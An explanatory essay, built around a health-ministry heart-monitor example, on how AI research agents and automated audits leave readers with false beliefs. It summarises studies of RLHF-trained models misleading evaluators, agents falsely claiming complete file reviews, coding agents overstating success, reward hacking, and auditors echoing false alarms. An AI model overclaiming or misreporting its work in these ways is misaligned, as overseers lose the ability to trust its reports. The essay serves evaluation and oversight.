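Most accuracy studies check a report one sentence or one citation at a time. A report can pass all these checks and still leave the health ministry with a false belief about heart monitors, even if everyone who worked on it wanted to inform the ministry.

### Lying, carelessness and indifference to truth

A consultant lies if he tells the ministry that monitoring saves money when he believes it does not. He can also deceive without lying, by describing only the successful trials so that the ministry draws the wrong conclusion. Both require an intention to mislead, unlike negligent misstatement, which in law is a false statement made carelessly to someone who reasonably relies on it. English law has recognised liability for such statements since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), in which an advertising agency lost money on a client whose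 bank had vouched for it. The bank did not have to pay because it had disclaimed responsibility.

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a speaker who, unlike a liar, does not care whether his words are true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied this idea to AI in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), arguing that a language model is designed to produce plausible text, so its true and false statements come from the same process. The description fits a language model on its own better than a deep research agent, which looks things up and may check its own links.

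In 2024, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the term "careless speech" for confident AI output that contains subtle errors, oversimplifications or bias. They worried more about small falsehoods that accumulate unnoticed than about spectacular ones, and they argued that developers should have a legal duty to make models that produce truthful output. The term is useful here because it applies whether or not a model can intend anything.

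If the ministry spends 10 million euros on monitors that keep nobody out of hospital, it loses the same amount whether the consultant lied or an agent misread a table. Intent matters when the ministry tries to recover the money. To prove fraud in England, it would have to show that the consultant knew his statement was false or did not care whether it was true. A consultant who submits AI output unread and assures the ministry that he checked it may come close to meeting that test. To prove negligence, the ministry would have to show that he owed it a duty of care and fell short of that duty, and his contract may limit the damages.

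The ministry can stop hiring a dishonest consultant, but if nobody was dishonest, it has to find the step where the false impression arose.

### Training that rewards approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers the second rates highly. If raters miss certain mistakes, the training can reward answers that contain them.

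*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

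After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward system and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. On the programming task, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The evaluators were not putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

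The models had become better at defending wrong answers. Before RLHF, a model might argue for one answer and end up supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programs the models wrote became harder to read but more often passed the evaluators' simple tests.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that measures a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A ministry therefore can't assume that a tool for catching deliberate deception will also catch unintended deception.

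The experiment used small models, far weaker than those of 2026, and evaluators had no time to read the whole passage. The size of the increase therefore can't be assumed to hold for current systems or careful readers, although an official with ten minutes for a long review is in a similar position. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the models misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the problem is caused by what the training rewards.

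Research on newer models has also examined whether they express too much certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe evidence that human raters penalise expressions of uncertainty and that models come to prefer confident wording after RLHF. They caution that this does not prove that RLHF makes models change the certainty of a text they rewrite. Their study measured wording, so it does not show whether readers accept more wrong answers.

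### Lost qualifications

When a scientific article reports that a drug worked in a particular group at a particular dose, a short summary has to leave something out. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the quantity or group ("patients in the trial" becomes "patients"), changing past tense to present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

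In one case, an article reported that two doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. The summary sounds like the article, but a doctor reading it would not know which doses had been tested or for how long.

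Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B summarized the same abstracts, they produced 26 to 73 more broad conclusions than the originals, depending on the model and the instructions. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's still contained 20 more broad conclusions. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

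The test counts even a change of tense, from "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase", as a broader claim, though few officials would notice or mind. But the most common change was the loss of a quantity or group, which could easily affect a decision. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests one possible cause is that models rate such unqualified claims as more credible than they should.

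Belem and colleagues ran the closest test on newer models, although they measured changes in certainty, not breadth. When a small model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased one radiology report, it turned a possible explanation for a finding into the definite explanation. Five models also summarised, paraphrased or simplified 500 academic abstracts, and between 15 and 25 per cent of the claims changed in certainty. Increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. An AI judge scored the changes, and people had checked its scoring only on single sentences.

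Larger models erred in different directions. When asked to rewrite scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty in 32 per cent of cases and lowered it in 24 per cent, while GPT-5.4 raised it in 15 per cent and lowered it in 31 per cent. An instruction to preserve certainty brought increases and decreases roughly into balance across the five smaller models, but about 40 per cent of the rewritten findings still differed in certainty from the original. A ministry reading one report can therefore be misled even if the errors balance out across hundreds of others.

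The two studies also differ on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent, and they recommend low settings. Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at zero. Both findings could be right, because a summary can describe the right group of patients and still drop the word "may".

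These changes can accumulate when an agent rewrites its own notes. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports five times in a row. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of the sentences more certain after one round and 40 per cent after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

An agent can also report each finding accurately but combine them into a conclusion that is too strong. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). They took the main conclusions from reports by seven systems, gathered evidence for and against each one from the report's own sources, and had a model score the mismatch between conclusion and evidence from 1 to 5. They treat a score of 3 or more as a sign that a conclusion is materially misleading.

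On questions about AI research, the share of conclusions at or above that score was 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 51 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. These figures are probably too high, because a person who scored a sample agreed with only 62 per cent of the scoring model's flags. If that rate held for every system, Sonnet's share would fall to about 37 per cent, before adding any cases the scoring model missed.

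Singha Roy and colleagues describe a report that claimed three techniques, used together, would keep a very large AI model fast. Each technique had saved computing time in some setting, but none of the sources had tested them together. The ministry's review could make the same mistake by combining separate trials of blood-pressure cuffs, nurse phone calls and alarm software into a recommendation for all three.

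The wording of a question can encourage an AI agent to overstate how clear its findings are. If an official asks which of two monitoring schemes is more promising, the question presupposes that one is, and the agent may drop qualifications to justify its choice. Asking what the official would need to know to choose between them leaves more room for an honest answer.

### A false source, repeated accurately

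An agent can faithfully report a source that is wrong. Zhu and colleagues gave 100 research tasks to six combinations of open-source software and language model, and placed misleading documents among the material the agents could retrieve. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion when there was no misleading document, but an average of 54.7 per cent did when there was one. For Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, the figure was 27 per cent with one misleading document and 54 per cent with three.

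The 54.7 per cent figure applies only when the agent has access to a misleading document. If this happened with 2 per cent of the ministry's questions, about 1 per cent of its reports would have a false conclusion for this reason. Nobody has measured how often it happens in ordinary use, and it surely varies by subject. A question about a commercial device that its manufacturer has written a lot about seems riskier than one about the boiling point of a solvent.

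Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on one of the open-source systems. Without either, the system adopted the false conclusion in 60 to 76 per cent of reports, depending on the language model. The first defence, an instruction to treat information as unverified until other sources confirmed it, reduced this to between 37 and 57 per cent. The second, a separate agent that checked the finished report, reduced it to between 20 and 58 per cent, but this agent searched the same contaminated material and could find the false document again. With one model, both defences together worked slightly worse than either alone.

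A report can summarize a source accurately and still give an official a false impression, because a source can mislead without containing false statements. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for example by stressing the one outcome that improved. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) reports that when language models simplified abstracts containing spin, the simplified versions tended to keep it.

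### Omission, balance, tone and long source lists

Readers find it hard to notice what a report leaves out. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' records. Most comments were positive, but where the physicians saw inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented content. They could look at the full record and knew what a summary ought to contain. Omissions are harder to notice for a minister reading a report on heart monitors, who has neither the full evidence nor the knowledge of what the report ought to contain.

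An agent can also mislead by giving one side too much weight. Suppose nine good trials found that monitoring made no difference, and one small trial found a benefit. If the agent gives each finding a paragraph and concludes that "the evidence is mixed", it has reported both accurately, but the official will probably imagine an even split among experts and may fund a pilot that the evidence does not justify. This false balance is the opposite of the one-sided answers that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found in response to slanted questions. Counting the arguments for and against would not reveal it, because the fault is in how much weight each side gets.

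A human adviser often sounds surer about some points than others, which helps the reader see where to be careful. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models stated an average confidence of 94 per cent regardless of the quality of their explanations. If the ministry's review uses the same firm tone for a result from ten trials and a guess about running costs, the official cannot tell which to question.

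A report can also mislead by being too cautious, so adding caution everywhere would not solve the problem. If every sentence contains "may", a ministry could reject a treatment that works. *CalBrief* (2026), a pilot study with 16 sets of scientific papers, found that an explicit policy for matching conclusions to the strength of the evidence made the briefings systematically too cautious.

A long source list can mislead because most readers will assume that somebody has read the sources, even if the report doesn't say so. Singha Roy and colleagues checked the traces of two systems that wrote 65 reports each. Claude Sonnet 5 cited 1,458 documents, or about 22 per report, and opened 2 per cent of them. GPT-5.6 Luna cited 496 and opened 19 per cent. For the rest, Luna worked from search snippets, typically under 600 characters long.

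Giving the models the full text of their sources helped, but mainly when they were also told to match their claims to the evidence. When Singha Roy and colleagues did both, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet and from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna. For Sonnet, the full text alone lowered the share only to 51 per cent, and the instruction alone to 44 per cent.

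### Three true sentences and a false conclusion

Suppose the ministry's one-page summary contains this invented passage:

> Twelve trials have tested home monitoring for heart failure. In the largest, monitored patients had 20 per cent fewer readmissions for heart failure over a year. Monitoring costs 40 euros a month, while an average hospital stay costs 6,000 euros.

All three sentences are true, and each cites a source that supports it. Most officials would conclude that monitoring keeps patients out of hospital and pays for itself. The results of the largest trial, per 100 patients over the year, show otherwise:

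| | Usual care | Home monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Readmissions for heart failure | 10 | 8 |
| Readmissions for other causes | 30 | 32 |
| All readmissions | 40 | 40 |
| Cost of hospital stays | €240,000 | €240,000 |
| Cost of monitoring | €0 | €48,000 |

The fall from 10 to 8 is indeed 20 per cent, but readmissions for other causes rose by two. Perhaps false alarms sent some patients to hospital. The ministry would pay 48,000 euros per 100 patients and save nothing on hospital stays. Even without the rise in other readmissions, avoiding two stays would save only 12,000 euros. The other eleven trials found no reduction in total readmissions either, but the phrase "twelve trials have tested" makes them sound like supporting evidence.

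An agent could write this passage without doing anything that looks dishonest. It might plan to find out whether monitoring reduces heart failure readmissions, because the trial was designed to measure that. Its notes would then contain the 20 per cent and omit the other causes. A separate search for costs would return a monthly price and the price of a stay, and the agent would put the two figures side by side.

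A repaired version could read:

> Twelve trials have tested home monitoring for heart failure, and none found fewer readmissions overall. In the largest, readmissions for heart failure fell from 10 to 8 per 100 patients over a year, but those for other causes rose from 30 to 32. Monitoring 100 patients for a year costs 48,000 euros, and in that trial it saved nothing on hospital stays.

The original summary contained no false sentences. The revision keeps the favourable result but also reports the outcome the ministry pays for, gives the numbers behind the percentage, and puts the costs on the same scale. To find the problem in the original, a reviewer would have to write down what the official is likely to conclude from it, then look in the trials for evidence against that conclusion.

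### Don't human consultants do all this too?

People also exaggerate findings. According to *Systematic reviews on tranexamic acid in shoulder arthroplasty frequently exhibit reporting bias*, 12 of 15 reviews of a drug used in shoulder surgery had spin in their abstracts. *The presence of spin is commonly found in the abstracts* reports spin in 12 of 16 reviews of robot-assisted knee surgery, and in ten of these the abstract overemphasised favourable results. Belem and colleagues cite estimates that the media inflate about 30 per cent of scientific findings. AI agents learn from this literature and search it, so some of their exaggeration probably began with people.

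The few direct comparisons favour human writers, but not conclusively. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with human summaries written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, and found that the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the AI summaries. But the human authors were specialists writing for other doctors, and press officers might have done worse. Belem and colleagues found changes in certainty in 24 per cent of human-written science news, compared with 44 to 75 per cent of AI versions of the same findings. The journalists had different instructions and perhaps more information, so the gap may not come from the models alone.

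Even if an agent's reports misled as often as a consultant's, the agent could do more damage because it can write far more of them. A consultant might need a month to write a review of heart monitors, while an agent can write one in less than an hour. An office that used to commission ten reports a year could therefore order hundreds. Unless the office also hires more people to check them, each report will get less attention.

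An error is harder to notice when many reports share it. Suppose three consultants each have a 10 per cent chance of overlooking the rise in other readmissions. If they work independently, all three will overlook it in only one case in 1,000. If they all use the same agent, which always fails on the same tenth of trials, they will all be wrong in one case in ten, and the ministry will take their agreement as confirmation. Real consultants are not fully independent, because they share training and read each other's reports. But a developer who discovers a fault in a shared agent may be able to correct it for every user at once.

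When a person does poor work, the writing often shows it. A consultant who did not understand the trials may write a muddled method section, contradict himself or avoid giving figures. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, this kind of inconsistency became rarer after RLHF, but the answers remained about as likely to be wrong. An official who has learned over twenty years to distrust badly written reports will therefore see little reason to distrust a fluent report that is wrong.

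The official may also lose motive as a clue. If the monitor's manufacturer paid for a review, she can expect it to exaggerate the benefits and can ask for the results it left out. An agent with no stake in the monitors may exaggerate their benefits because of how it condensed its notes, or understate them because of how someone worded the question. She would then have to check for both errors.

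## Can AI-written audits and evaluation summaries be relied on?

An official who doubts the review's figure for readmissions can look up the trial it came from, but she has no similar source to check when a document describes an AI agent's own work or assesses another AI system. Suppose the ministry has an agent test the monitor's alarm software on recordings from 300 patients and summarise the results on one page. Only the trace (the log of the agent's actions) shows whether the agent opened all 300, and the official will probably never see it.

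For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about agent failures, including agents misdescribing their own actions. Users thought the more severe failures were also harder to notice. These impressions don't show what users actually overlook, but several recent studies have compared agents' reports with their traces.

### Claims to have read every file

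Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review tasks. The tasks were to plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and look for problems in each of three software projects. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The files were short enough for every model to take in at once, and the instructions asked the agent to say how much it had covered.

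A program then checked the record of each agent's tool calls and counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. This rule is generous, since a long document could count as touched after the agent had read one sentence of it. For runs that left files untouched, a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the list of those files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or claimed a complete review.

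Smyth and colleagues had also planted faults in the files, such as problems in the software, and counted how many each group of runs failed to report:

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files out and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

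More than two thirds of the runs were incomplete, and 80 per cent of those misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. This rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Models also misled in different ways. Whenever Claude Opus 5 failed to mention a gap, it also claimed the review was complete, while Grok 4.6 usually said nothing about the gap.

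Agents reported 83 per cent of the planted faults when they had read all the relevant lines, and 2 per cent when they had not. They missed the most faults in the runs where they admitted a gap in their reading, but readers of those reports knew the job was unfinished and could send it back, whereas an official who reads "all 300 recordings reviewed" has no reason to do so.

Some agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, other agents that report back to them. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents for six of the models. Using subagents generally made coverage more complete, but 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that still had gaps misled the reader, depending on the model.

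These rates overstate what would happen in ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and scattered the evidence after simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the tasks harder for Claude models. But the judge was also a Claude model and may have graded other Claude models leniently. Lenient grading would not affect the count of untouched files, which came directly from the tool records.

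Smyth and colleagues suggest two possible causes, though they tested neither. Training may reward a convincing final message because whoever grades it can't see that the work is missing. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they claimed, so the model never learned to distinguish finishing a job from saying it had finished. OpenAI has tried to correct the problem in an earlier model, o3, by rewarding it for reporting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 94 per cent of their incomplete runs.

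### Coding agents that report success

Agents that write software also overstate their results when they work for real users. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations between developers and coding agents on public software projects. They collected cases in which a user challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3 per cent) overstated the success of the work. The rest mostly misreported a number or a test result, gave a wrong technical explanation, or credited work to the wrong part of the project.

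In most of the examples that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent did some real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, ran 225 tests successfully and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project. Another agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the old version, which was still running.

The figure of 69.3 per cent is a share of the admitted errors, so it does not show how often agents overstate success. A claim could enter the collection only if a user noticed something wrong. Users are probably quicker to notice that a program doesn't work than that the agent miscounted its files, so false reports of success may be over-represented among the errors collected.

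To gauge how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues compared a separate random sample of 435 work reports with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37 per cent. They caution that this figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for all the conversations. Some claims could not be settled from the records, and developers who agree to publish their conversations may not be typical. Still, the finding suggests that unfaithful reports are common outside tests designed to provoke them.

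The ministry's agent could make the same kind of mistake by testing the alarm software on simulated readings and reporting that "the alarm works". The trace would show that the software really passed the test, but the ministry wants to know whether the version it is about to buy works in patients' homes. The agent should therefore state in its summary which version it tested, under what conditions, and what remains untested.

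### Real numbers in the wrong place

An agent can also run an experiment, save the results and then copy the wrong result into its report. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 research papers by nine AI agents that had each attempted fifteen open scientific problems. A language model had already checked the papers for integrity and passed only 21. Commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication, so the study checked individual numbers against the agents' own files to see whether the agents had invented them.

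They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 211 were results rather than settings or other numbers, and 53 of the 211 lacked support. Six of the 53 could not be found in the agents' files. The other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method, but the score belonged to the method it was meant to improve on. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in its files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds.

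The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81 per cent of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. The estimate comes from one set of papers in the computational and physical sciences. The labellers were members of the research team, though they worked without seeing the automated results.

An auditor who searches the agent's files for each reported number will miss most of these errors, because the number does appear in the files. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, such a search accepted 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. They therefore wrote a program that compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the files. To guard against coincidental matches, the program certifies a reported value such as 0.4583 only if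 it fits the files better than slightly different values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593.

Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 were traceable to the right result. But most of the numbers it did not certify were also correct, so a missing certificate is a reason to check the number, not evidence of an error. A certificate shows where a number came from, but the experiment behind it could still be badly designed.

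A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled the numbers using the same evidence. It accepted 95 per cent of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones, or 40 per cent. Among cases not used to adjust the methods, the model and the program both accepted 52 numbers and were right about 51 of them. The ministry could get a similar benefit by having an ordinary program trace the figures it can and a person check the rest, with a language model suggesting which to check first.

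### Auditors that pass on false alarms

When one AI system audits another, the auditor often has only the other system's report. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested this situation in a simulated six-step supply chain. An agent at each step examined the paperwork for a delivery and filed a report. An auditing model then read the reports to decide whether a fault had occurred and who had caused it. All six agents in a chain ran on the same small model, either GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5.

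Some deliveries had no fault. When every agent correctly reported this, the auditor accused nobody in any of 7,996 cases. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4 per cent of cases with the GPT-4.1 Mini chain and 62.6 per cent with the Claude Haiku 4.5 chain. The second figure comes from only 281 cases, since that chain raised few false alarms. The auditor rejected some of the false alarms, but a reader would probably take a finding of blame as independent confirmation of the alarm.

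The auditor also performed poorly when there was a real fault and the agents blamed the wrong step. With the GPT-4.1 Mini chain, it found the true origin in 4 per cent of these cases when it read the agents' reports, compared with 60 per cent when it read the original paperwork. This was partly because each report included a line giving the agent's "suspected origin" of the fault. When Arslan deleted only that line, the auditor found the true origin in 45 per cent of cases.

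Deleting the line did harm when the agents' suspicions were right, cutting the auditor's accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent. Arslan expresses the overall effect as

Δ = P(wrong) × Δ(wrong) + P(correct) × Δ(correct)

where P is the share of cases in which the agents' suspicions are wrong or correct, and each Δ on the right is the change in accuracy in those cases. For the GPT-4.1 Mini chain, the gain is 41.2 percentage points when the agents are wrong and the loss is 14.7 points when they are right. The two balance when the agents are wrong in about 26 per cent of cases. With the Claude Haiku 4.5 chain, the balance is at about 25 per cent. Below that, the auditor does better with the agents' suspicions in front of it.

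This part was exploratory, and the supply chain was artificial. The main auditor was a mid-range model, but stronger ones had a similar weakness. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found more true origins after Arslan removed the misleading suspicions, although he did not test them for false alarms about faultless deliveries. In a second simulation, about software delivery, removing the agents' suspicions helped when the agents were wrong and did no clear harm when they were right.

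If the agent that tested the alarm software blames failures on the hospital's wireless network, the ministry could ask the auditor to examine the logs before reading the agent's conclusion. The auditor's explanation would then be some evidence of the cause, whether or not it matched the agent's.

### What automated audits catch

An auditor given the original work may still miss its faults. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested CrossAudit, a system in which a model from one developer checks work by a model from another. Ordinary programs handle checks that need no judgement, such as whether a file exists.

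Dong used short programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Some were faulty but had passed the tests that came with the task, and only hidden tests exposed the faults. After reading each program once, the auditor flagged 10.7 per cent of the 110 faulty ones. After eight readings, it had flagged 30.0 per cent of the faulty programs and 16.0 per cent of the 150 correct ones at least once.

At these rates, if the ministry had 100 such programs and 20 were faulty, the auditor would flag about 6 of the faulty ones and 13 of the correct ones. About two thirds of its warnings would be false alarms, and it would miss about 14 faulty programs. These faults are harder to find than most because one set of tests had already missed them.

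Part of the problem was incomplete instructions. Auditors from three model families completely missed 57 of the faulty programs. Two language models judged that in 44 of these, the written task didn't specify how the program should behave in the situation where it failed. For instance, a program for the monitor might treat a missing blood-pressure reading as normal. If the ministry never specified how to handle missing readings, the auditor has no requirement to check that behavior against.

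Automated audits did better on reports of scientific results. Dong altered some reports so that they no longer agreed with the results file and the log of the run. An ordinary program that traced each number to its source caught all 49 of these. It caught none of another 25 cases, in which the report, the file and the log all contained the same wrong result, because there was no mismatch to find. The model, which could recognise that a result looked wrong, flagged 23 of those 25 and correctly identified the fault in 21.

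The model and a program based on the data's documentation also complemented each other in checks of 140 faulty items of data. The program flagged 92 and the model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, missing a fifth of the faulty items. The model also wrongly flagged 2.9 per cent of the clean items.

Language models have particular difficulty with rules that apply over time, such as a rule that every invoice must eventually be paid. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested how well models spot violations of such rules in long records in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*. Accuracy fell as the relevant events moved further apart and the number of rules increased. Results improved when a model labelled the events and a program based on formal logic checked their order. With this method, even small models matched or beat leading models that worked alone. The ministry could use it to check whether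 a nurse phoned after every missed reading.

### The instructions change the findings

The same auditor can reach different results depending on how someone describes the task. Dong tested the auditor on scientific programs that each did one step of a larger problem. When the task description covered the whole problem, the auditor flagged 88 per cent of the faulty programs but also 69 per cent of the correct ones, sometimes because one step did not solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the description to cover only the single step, the auditor flagged 73 per cent of the faulty programs and 36 per cent of the correct ones. In the earlier tests on short programs, adding one sentence that told the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56.

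Background material can have an even larger effect. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a tool in which an auditing model invents a situation to provoke bad behaviour in another model. Judging models then score the result from 1 to 10. One behaviour was reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible coding task.

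Slater and colleagues gave some auditors a real software project to make their invented situations more realistic. In two pairings of auditor and tested model, the average score for reward hacking fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. The other two pairings already had scores near the minimum. The researchers gave other auditors records of how the tested model had behaved on a similar test, which raised the scores in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the paper describing that test produced most of the same rise, so the records added little.

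Neither kind of material consistently affected the other two behaviours, flattering the user and following harmful instructions. Each combination had only about 20 runs, and the records had no effect in a follow-up that described reward hacking differently. But a reader who saw only "average score 1.3" would not know that the same model had scored 4.8 before the auditor received the software project. An evaluation summary should therefore include the auditor's full instructions and materials, and preferably the results of several versions.

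### Why a second model from the same family adds little

A ministry with doubts about one AI audit might commission another. How much that helps depends on whether the two auditors make the same mistakes. Take the model that accepted 95 per cent of traceable numbers and 40 per cent of misattributed ones, and suppose that a number is as likely to be traceable as misattributed. When the model accepts it, the odds that it is traceable become

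1 × (0.95 / 0.40) ≈ 2.4 to 1

or about 70 per cent. If a second auditor with the same error rates also accepts the number, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, the odds rise to about 5.6 to 1, or 85 per cent. But if it always makes the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70 per cent, however many more such auditors the ministry adds.

Models from one developer probably share much of their training text and many training methods, so they are likely to miss some of the same faults. Dong compared auditors from different developers on programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. After eight readings, the fault detection rate of a stronger model from Haiku's developer was 26 percentage points lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

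This result is not clear evidence for using outside auditors, because the model from the same developer also flagged far fewer correct programs and ran with a different randomness setting. When Dong counted every comment as a flag, including minor ones, that model caught more faults than GPT-5.6 Terra but also raised more false alarms. It may have detected many of the faults but rated them too minor to block the program.

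Evidence that AI judges favour agents from their own developer is also inconclusive. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 research papers, and OpenAI's two agents got the best results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. Claude was more lenient overall, passing 12 papers where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Its extra leniency was greatest towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference could have been due to chance. Claude also rated OpenAI's papers the cleanest, as GPT-6 Astra had.

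Even without favouritism, agreement between two Claude models or two GPT models is weak evidence, so a model from another developer is a better choice for a second opinion. It should still read the original records, because any model can repeat a false alarm if it sees only a summary.

### Developers that use their own models as raters

AI developers face this problem when they evaluate their own products, because testing produces more traces than people can read. They publish many of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". Anthropic acknowledges in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour it found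 in coding work.

These disclosures are useful, and a ministry should ask any supplier for similar ones. But they raise a question about every evaluation in which the developer uses such a model to rate work or write the summary. Suppose a developer has its model rate a sample of completed projects to estimate how much of its research the model now leads. If the model reads work reports written by other copies of itself, it may accept overstated claims of success, which would make the published percentage too high.

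The trend could still be informative. If the rater always overstates the model's share by about the same amount, a rise from one month to the next is real. This requires the developer to keep the rater and its instructions the same. If the developer switches to each new model as the rater, part of the rise may come from the new rater giving higher ratings for the same work. The agents could also claim more credit in their reports over time, which would raise the ratings even if the rater never changed.

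A developer could address much of this by having people rate a random sample of the same projects from the traces and publishing how often the model agreed with them. It could also have a model from another company rate the sample. The check need not be very large, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues found with only 30 papers that a different judge would double the number of passes. Without such a check, readers of a system card can't tell how much a percentage depends on the choice of rater.

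### The case for AI audits

The same studies also contain good evidence for AI audits. GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 research papers four times and searched the files behind them. Few institutions could afford to pay people to do this. An audit firm normally examines a sample of a client's records. An AI auditor could read many more, though somebody would need to check the trace to confirm that it had.

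AI auditors can also be more consistent than people. The AI's four judgements of each paper agreed on 90 per cent of the criteria. When one of the human labellers unknowingly relabelled 20 numbers, only 75 per cent of the new labels matched the earlier ones. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different and the human sample was tiny. A consistent auditor may also be consistently wrong, but its errors are easier to study and correct than those of someone whose standards vary.

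AI auditors sometimes notice defects that people have missed. Dong prepared reports and data that were meant to be clean, in order to measure an AI auditor's false alarms, but found that some of its flags pointed to real defects. Counting all such flags as false alarms would have made the auditor look worse than it was. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 71 human auditors in which AI assistance raised the success rate of attempts to make a shopping assistant misbehave from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, although participants often accepted the AI's draft reports with little change.

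AI audits of agents' work reports are particularly promising when the auditor has the trace, the record of the agent's work. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that extracts each claim from a report and compares it with the trace, guided by the kinds of error they had found earlier. It caught 87 per cent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 per cent of its warnings were correct. When they just asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of its warnings were correct. They tested both on reports from the same collection of conversations in which they had found those kinds of error, so the detector may do less well on other kinds of work.

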